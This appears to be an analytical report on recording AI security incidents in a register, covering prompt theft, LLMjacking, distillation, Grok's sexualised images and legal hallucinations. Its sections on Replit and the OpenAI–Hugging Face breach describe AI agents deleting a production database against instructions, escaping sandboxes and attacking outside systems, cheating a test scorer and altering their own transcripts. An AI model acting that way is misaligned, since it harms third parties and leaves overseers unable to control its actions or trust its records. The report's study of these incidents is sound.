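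Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one link, someone posted it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. A scanner would not explain this. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it had access to a stored copy. KBY Technologies takes this as evidence that the full prompt was stored. But MiniMax admits to storing links, and an employee looking into Dragos's complaint might have found the link and shown it to colleagues. MiniMax's statement did not address the Feishu chat, or later attempts by unknown people to download private code that Dragos's prompts had mentioned.

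The test is much weaker at identifying people. One intruder used secrets from two of the breached providers together on a single rented server, which suggests that the same person or group had compromised both. But the server is little help in identifying who rented it. Dragos also recorded activity from the Moscow region involving links sent to MiniMax, but this did not establish that anyone in Russia had opened them.

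The results also cannot establish a rate of theft. Three breached providers is a minimum, because a thief who read a prompt and left the bait alone would have triggered no alarm. But Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* cautions that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that OpenRouter also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which offers one model from one provider, and had not named the three providers by 1 December. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that Phala, Together AI and Novita published disclosures of their own, and that nothing in the report connects those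 disclosures to the removals. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said that the removed providers are the three breached hosts, so an editor who matches the lists because each has three companies could accuse the wrong one.

### Stolen keys and who buys them

The people who stole Dragos's AWS keys looked for files and also tried to switch on Amazon's AI models and create new keys for them. Access to a powerful model is worth money, and a thief with a customer's key can use the model at the customer's expense. The security company Sysdig, which named this crime *LLMjacking* in 2024, estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

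Thieves collect keys from public code, infected computers and badly protected servers, then test which ones work. A reseller often puts the working keys behind a proxy, a server that passes requests along. The proxy adds a stolen key to the buyer's prompt and forwards it to the AI company, which bills the key's owner. If the owner cancels the key, the proxy switches to another so that the buyer's service continues. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* points out that stolen access also helps criminals avoid detection, because the account belongs to someone else.

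Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how such a business divides its work. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that the group had used customers' stolen keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service, built software to bypass the safeguards, and sold access along with instructions for making forbidden images, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Some members created the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and users made the images. Microsoft seized a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

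These are one party's claims in a civil suit, although Microsoft ran the service and could see which keys were used to make which images. Microsoft conceded in its first complaint that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys, but later said the group had scraped exposed credentials from public sources. The case needs two labels, one for the unauthorised use of customers' accounts and one for evading Microsoft's limits on what the model may produce.

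Much of what security companies report about this trade happens before any theft. Enterprise Security Tech describes two internet addresses that, starting on 28 December 2025, contacted more than 70 LLM endpoints and opened over 80,000 sessions in eleven days. They sent harmless messages such as "hi", apparently to learn which model would answer and whether anything blocked them. A register should file this as reconnaissance, however many sessions there were. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports actual exploitation of LiteLLM, but on honeypots, which are decoy systems Wiz set up to attract attackers. Breaking into a real LiteLLM server could expose the keys for every AI service behind it.

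### How to copy a model by asking it questions

An attacker can steal a model by copying the file that holds its weights. In March 2023, for instance, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online while Meta was giving them only to approved researchers. Model extraction doesn't require this file, because the attacker uses the model's answers to build a copy.

The spam filter that adds up points is easy to copy if it shows its scores. An attacker can copy the whole table by sending five emails with one feature each and reading off the points, such as +3 for "prize". If the filter shows only whether it blocked an email, each answer reveals less. Suppose the threshold is 5 points, and an email with one "prize" gets through but an email with two is blocked. The word must then be worth at least 2.5 points and less than 5, and the attacker needs more emails to narrow this down.

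An LLM has billions of numbers, and nobody can work them all out this way. Carlini and colleagues did recover one complete layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), but the usual aim is to imitate the model's behaviour:

1. Choose a skill, such as repairing software, and prepare a large number of tasks that need it.
2. Send the tasks to the target model, usually from many accounts.
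3. Save the answers, with the model's reasoning if it shows any.
4. Discard the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
5. Train another model to give the remaining answers to the same tasks.
6. Test the new model on fresh tasks, and collect more examples where it does badly.

Distillation means training one model on another's output. Companies routinely do it with their own models, but it becomes an incident when the owner of the copied model forbids it. The copy acquires only the skills the attacker sampled, so "stole the model" is usually an overstatement.

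### Anthropic's allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had gained access through proxy services.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Skills sought | Evidence Anthropic described |
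|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Accounts with synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

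Anthropic said that it detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Thousands of unconnected customers would be unlikely to switch together that quickly.

None of the three laboratories immediately answered news organisations' requests for comment. DeepSeek had already replied to a similar accusation from OpenAI in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This could plausibly explain why a model sounds like ChatGPT, but it would not explain coordinated accounts sending prompts to Claude.

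Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot verify its attribution. It also competes with all three companies and has campaigned for tighter limits on chip exports to China. The evidence it describes, if accurate, is good evidence of who sent the queries but much weaker evidence of what the laboratories gained. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled its own R1 into smaller models. By comparison, 150,000 exchanges could help to teach a particular skill but could hardly reproduce Claude, while MiniMax's alleged 13 million could have contributed much more.

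Other American companies made similar claims that month. Google reported the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had hidden behind third-party routers to reach its models. People recording these claims should label them all "alleged by the provider" and use separate fields for the querying and the training of a rival model.

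### Why extraction looks like ordinary use

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account, which a programmer using a coding assistant could easily reach. The individual prompts may not look suspicious either, since a request to fix a program is the same whether the sender wants the program or a training example.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to send thousands of similar prompts, such as sorting customer complaints or comparing models before buying one. Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic. Blocking such a network would stop the extraction but also cut off people who were only trying to use Claude, perhaps without knowing how the reseller had obtained access.

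Comparing accounts provides better evidence. A shared payment card, or the same unusual task divided neatly among hundreds of accounts, suggests one operator. But this doesn't establish the operator's purpose, because a company testing a model might organise its work the same way. The most direct proof would be the accused laboratory's training records, which its accusers rarely see.

### The logs that establish each loss

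| Loss | Logs that would establish it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked conversation | Access records showing which conversation went to which account or address | The AI company or its hosting provider |
| Memorised training data | The model's full input and output, and a matching passage in the training data | The AI company; researchers may have a public copy of the passage |
| A prompt stolen on its way to a model | The route the prompt took, and any later use of a secret in it | Each company on the route; the secret's owner |
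| A stolen key | The time, network address, model and cost of each request made with the key | The AI company; the customer may see only the bill |
| A copied model | Queries and payment details compared across accounts; training records for the suspected copy | The AI company; the suspected copier |

Keeping these logs is also a risk, since the database DeepSeek left open contained logs. To investigate a stolen key, the company can keep the time, address and cost of each request and delete the text, which adds little evidence. Memorisation and extraction are harder to prove without the text, so a customer who insists on Zero Data Retention also makes them harder for the provider to investigate.

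## Agents that acted beyond their authority

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his approval. The agent deleted the app's production database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, apologised and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases.

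The agent's *permissions*, meaning what the software let it do, included deleting the database, but Lemkin had not given it the *authority* to do so. The product itself caused the breach, without an intruder and without orders from its maker or user. A register built to record who broke in and what they wanted does not fit such a case. The entry should record a breach of integrity and availability, later repaired, with "agent exceeded its instructions" as the cause. Lemkin also published the agent's own explanation that it had panicked. A model produces such an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

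### The attack on Hugging Face

A year later, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To find the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct route to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. They exploited flaws in Artifactory to get out of the sandboxes and reach Hugging Face.

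OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026. These are its main dates, in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time an OpenAI team notices notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory |
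| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic; responders find the compromise and take it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running |
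| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A doctored dataset makes a Hugging Face server reveal secret credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 12–13 July | Agents copy private data and source code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
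| 19 July | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to agents inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and started a program with high privileges in another. They also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They made a change in one repository and proposed merging it into the product, but nobody did. The entry should therefore list breaches of both confidentiality and integrity.

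The effect on Hugging Face's customers appears to have been much smaller. According to an account quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

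The attack also affected other organisations. The agents used the Modal customer's application as a base for attacking Hugging Face, and stored stolen material in an account belonging to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Modal says that its platform was not compromised, so a register should name its customer as the victim. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

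OpenAI was also a victim. On 19 July, agents took control of part of its research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI treats this incident as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face, so the incident needs its own linked record. Some of the agents ran on an unreleased model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but with different later training. It would be an easy mistake to enter "Astra" in the model field.

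### How many agents there were

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the models' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

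An "agent" here means one run of a model on one task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these runs, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95% of the 700 agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays 17,613 logged actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Neither number shows how many agents were involved, since one agent may perform thousands of actions. A register should list the number of actions and the number of agents separately, with the source of each count.

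### Discovery, disclosure and repair

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses an LLM to sort security alerts flagged the compromise. When staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines.

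The announcement of 16 July, made within about three days of the last activity, described an autonomous agent system whose underlying model had not been identified. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had left with Organization 1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation.

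Nine days passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's credentials and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. The earlier delays matter more for prevention. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access about 46 days before the break-in, and on-call staff let the tests continue after an alert 14 days before it. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it.

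Both companies had a lot to repair:

- Hugging Face closed the routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.
- OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had created. It reported shutting down the family of research models by 23 July, but found another copy still running on 29 July.

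The clean-up missed some evidence on the public internet. On 25 September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that outside investigators had recovered from public web links. Some contained Hugging Face's credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and that it had revoked the credentials in July, but it had not known about this list of links. The investigators include staff of Parse, a start-up whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June. A record marked "contained, July 2026" should specify that this refers to the agents' access, since the traces stayed online for more than two months.

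### Where the accounts differ

The accounts match on the main facts but differ on when the attack began. Hugging Face's replay starts at 02:28 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first leak from a Hugging Face server to 11 July. The likely reason, quoted by the link blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, is that Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from logs on a code sandbox. The replay also shows the attack beginning in a third party's sandbox. The breach of Hugging Face should be dated from 11 July, with 9 July recorded as the start of the preparations.

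OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. In July, it called it a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, it called it a research prototype not intended for release and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The later wording comes from a fuller investigation, but a good record includes both descriptions and their dates.

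The accounts differ more on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that serve as proof of success. The reasoning text they generated as they worked shows that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained improperly. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

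Accounts also differ on whether the logs were altered. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. The alterations were small, obvious tests of a technique for disguising commands, so they probably don't change the overall account. But the transcripts were the researchers' main evidence, so anyone citing them should mention the alterations.

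Their investigation was independent within limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already published, and one was added at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7–13 July. The researchers give it as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they examined date from 7 July or later. The warnings in May and OpenAI's response were out of scope. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the researchers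 could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, 2026). The tests dated back to April, so the earliest events may have gone undisclosed for more than three months.

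In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 systems. This figure is better evidence of harm than the download totals reported after most package attacks, because a downloaded package may never run. However, several of the 15 systems could belong to one owner.

The case also fits two categories. Whoever installed the package suffered a supply-chain attack and needed the same clean-up as if a criminal had uploaded it. For Anthropic, it was a test that went beyond its limits. A register with only one entry for each event should record "supply-chain attack" as the method and "agent exceeded its authority" as the cause.

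### Why agents do this

Misconfigured or badly designed tests are one explanation. In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration could explain how the models came to reach real organisations, but not whether they recognised those organisations as real. The evidence on ExploitGym is more detailed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some are probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Taken at face value, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

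(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An agent with an impossible task had much more reason to look for a way around it. Unsolved tasks may also have kept agents working longer, giving them more time to find the message board. OpenAI reports that participation could rise with both task difficulty and the amount of reasoning.

Excessive permissions explain the Replit case well. If the agent had been unable to write to the production database, the database's safety would not have depended on Lemkin's instruction. Excessive permissions also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to Artifactory, which helped them gain administrator control in June. On Hugging Face's side, Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* points to a credential that gave access to everything instead of one thing. But OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new research workloads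 on 5 and 6 July, and within two days agents had found another way out through previously unknown flaws. Tighter permissions would have slowed these agents, but there is little reason to think they would have been enough.

The best explanation for the agents' behaviour is that they were trying to succeed in the test by means they had no authority to use. Their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in each target program. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because it might help the group to cheat. The requests to join came from other agents, which somewhat resembles indirect prompt injection, though no outsider had planted them.

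OpenAI's review of the main model's training supports this explanation. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden library and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of unauthorised probing became more common over part of the training.

Such behaviour also depends on the setting. In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. These results are preliminary and come from the company that sells the products. If they hold up, misbehaviour rates measured in a bare test environment cannot be applied to customers' use of the same model.

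These explanations are compatible. An impossible task gave the agents a reason to cheat, weak barriers gave them the opportunity, and training had rewarded similar behaviour. To find out how much each contributed, researchers would have to rerun the main model, changing one condition at a time. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had blocked access to the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

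METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to the same article. A security register should not include all of them. An agent that invents the result of a calculation misleads its user, but this is a security breach only if the agent also exceeded a limit on its use.

### Who counts as the attacker?

When Hugging Face went to law enforcement, it had good reason to think a criminal was directing the agents. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

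Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disabled thousands of computers after a graduate student released it in 1988. One difference is that the student put his program on the internet deliberately, while OpenAI tried to keep its agents off it. But OpenAI had removed the agents' safeguards, given them hacking tasks and let the tests continue after a warning. Schneier also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

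A register can record the agents as the *acting system*, OpenAI as the *operator*, and "none known" for the person who ordered the attack, without settling who is legally to blame. Writing "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face" would imply an order that nobody has found. "No attacker" would be just as misleading, because the agents stole credentials and used them on purpose, at least in the sense that they planned each step in their reasoning.

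SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first account as the victim's view and says OpenAI supplied the part that Hugging Face could not see. If the two accounts are coded separately, they look like different incidents.

| Field | Hugging Face's side | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Part played by AI | Attacker | Product under test that malfunctioned |
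| What the event breached | Confidentiality and integrity of production systems | Limits on the agents' use; integrity of OpenAI's own research systems |
| Start | 11 July 2026 | 8 July for the final escape; 26 May for the first internet access through Artifactory |
| Discovery | By 16 July, through its own alerts | 20 July, after an alert about other activity |
| Malicious intent | Suspected at first; none known on the operator's part | None known |
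| Root cause | Flaws in dataset processing; credentials with too much access | Flaws in Artifactory; impossible tasks; training that rewarded cheating |
| Nearest category | Ordinary intrusion | Excessive agency, in OWASP's list |

The victim's side is easy to classify. Akamai notes that every step in its summary of the attack already has an identifier in MITRE's catalogues, and that none would have seemed unusual in a security test in 2015. The developer's side is harder to classify because NIST's scheme and ATLAS assume an attacker. OWASP's "excessive agency" is the closest category, but it doesn't cover a test that rewarded the wrong behaviour.

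The two records should share an event number so that the incident is counted only once. They also need several fields that Bieringer and colleagues' incident form lacks or covers only loosely.

| Missing field | Entry for the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Operator, and whether anyone ordered the act | OpenAI; no order known |
| Authority: the instruction or limit that the agent crossed | Use only the specified weakness; stay inside the sandbox |
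| Permissions: what the agent could technically do | Fetch packages through Artifactory; no direct internet access |
| Setting, and safeguards switched off | Internal capability test; hacking safeguards off |
| Number of agents, and who counted them | About 700 in the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues |
| First internal warning, and the decision taken | About 26 May, response unclear; 27 June, tests continued |
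| Condition of the logs | About 7% of the examined transcripts altered in places |

The authority field should quote the instruction wherever possible. For the Replit case, it would quote Lemkin's order to change nothing without approval. Without that quotation, a reader might take the deletion for an ordinary software fault.

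## False output, harmful content and criminal use

Many entries in the general incident registers concern chatbots that gave false answers, image generators that produced abusive images, or criminals who used a model as a tool. These events can do serious damage, but they fit security schemes poorly because usually nobody has breached an AI system. Each kind is a security matter only under certain conditions.

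### Why fluent text can be wrong

LLMs can produce plausible falsehoods, called *hallucinations*. An LLM learns patterns from its training text, including those of spelling, so it rarely misspells words. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but the model can still produce a date that looks right. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

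The paper explains them by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement, and judging whether a given statement is true. Anyone can turn a model into a judge by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Suppose this judge then faces an equal mix of true statements and random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − calibration gap

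The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. The other correction is also small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right date. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get nearly 20% wrong when it writes them. A simpler rule applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

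Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving that answer zero points, the same as a wrong answer, and a right answer one point. A model that is 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and "I don't know" would score higher. The bound is a mathematical result, but the explanation based on scoring is only plausible, and developers could test it by changing the scores.

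For a security register, the useful conclusion is that false output needs no attacker and no corrupted data.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but could not get the refund.

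In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, the airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

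The tribunal found that the chatbot's answer was misleading, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It did not determine why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so the answer may have come from a badly written fixed script. Classifying the case as an LLM hallucination is therefore a guess, and the entry should read "model type: unknown".

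Nobody had tampered with the chatbot, so this was not a security incident. If an intruder had rewritten the refund rule, the same answer would have resulted from a breach of integrity.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed many documents that cite nonexistent cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about these filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

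Legal citations always follow the same format, which makes them easy for a model to imitate, as Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The article describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without checking it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a course.

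The total of 2,334 is a count of court decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes misquotations of real cases, so not every entry has an invented citation. The number of affected filings is probably much higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that courts miss many hallucinations, leave others out of their decisions, and often issue decisions that researchers cannot easily search. About 70% of the cases in June came from the United States, but Charlotin says US court records are also easier to get.

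New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, though late additions could raise that figure. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He also thinks that there are not that many cases "all things considered", although he has built a tool for detecting them and might benefit from more alarm.

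### When a false answer helps an attacker

Fictitious software packages make slopsquatting possible, so they are more dangerous than fictitious court cases, which mislead judges but don't breach any system. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the measurement from *We Have a Package for You!* on five newer models, with about 40,000 outputs from each. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package mentions named a package that did not exist. The lowest rate has hardly changed since the earlier study, in which the best model had a rate of 3.59%.

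GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per output (2.15%), largely because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

A package name invented by a model is a model error until somebody exploits it. If an attacker publishes malware under that name, the register can record an attempted supply-chain attack, or a breach if somebody installs the package and the malware runs. A false answer also becomes a security matter if an outsider caused it, for instance by planting a passage in the document store. Investigators should therefore save all the input the model received before it answered.

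### The Grok images

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answers requests in public on his social network, X. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature for altering real photographs. Newswav reports that users could have it undress people or place them in sexual positions. The results included images of children.

Several groups measured the scale of sexualised image generation by Grok. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and described its method in *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. AI Forensics, a research group, studied posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit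 image generation on Grok*.

| | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models with manual checks | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over the nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January, sorted with an AI tool | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
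| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January | 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" |

The figures differ partly because the groups counted different things. Sampling error could shift the CCDH's total by only about 30,000 either way, so mistakes by the sorting tool matter more. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images that probably showed children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone could shift it by about a fifth.

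Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its total combines altered photographs of real people with images of invented people. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless calls all 3 million "non-consensual" in an AI-written summary. None of the three studies counted images of real people made without their consent. A careful entry would read "1.8 to 3 million sexualised images, depending on the definition and period; number showing real people unknown".

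### What X and the regulators did

X first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January xAI let only paying users edit existing images. X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people on 14 January, 16 days after the image-editing feature appeared.

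Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports. In the United States, Grok was still running with limited government intervention on 19 January (Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026)).

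Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the legal duties at issue, which include removing illegal content quickly and reassessing risks before any significant change to the service. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

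Nine months later Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X did, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. The investigation has already led to one change in X's service, after Ofcom discovered that accounts without an age check could still reach some pornography there.

### A failure of product limits

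The people who made these images typed requests into a public feature, without a stolen password or a flaw in X's software. The distinction between authority and permissions applies here, as it does when an agent deletes a database. X's warning shows that users had no authority to make illegal content, but the feature gave them the technical means. Those who made illegal images exceeded a limit on Grok's use, even though nothing in the product enforced it.

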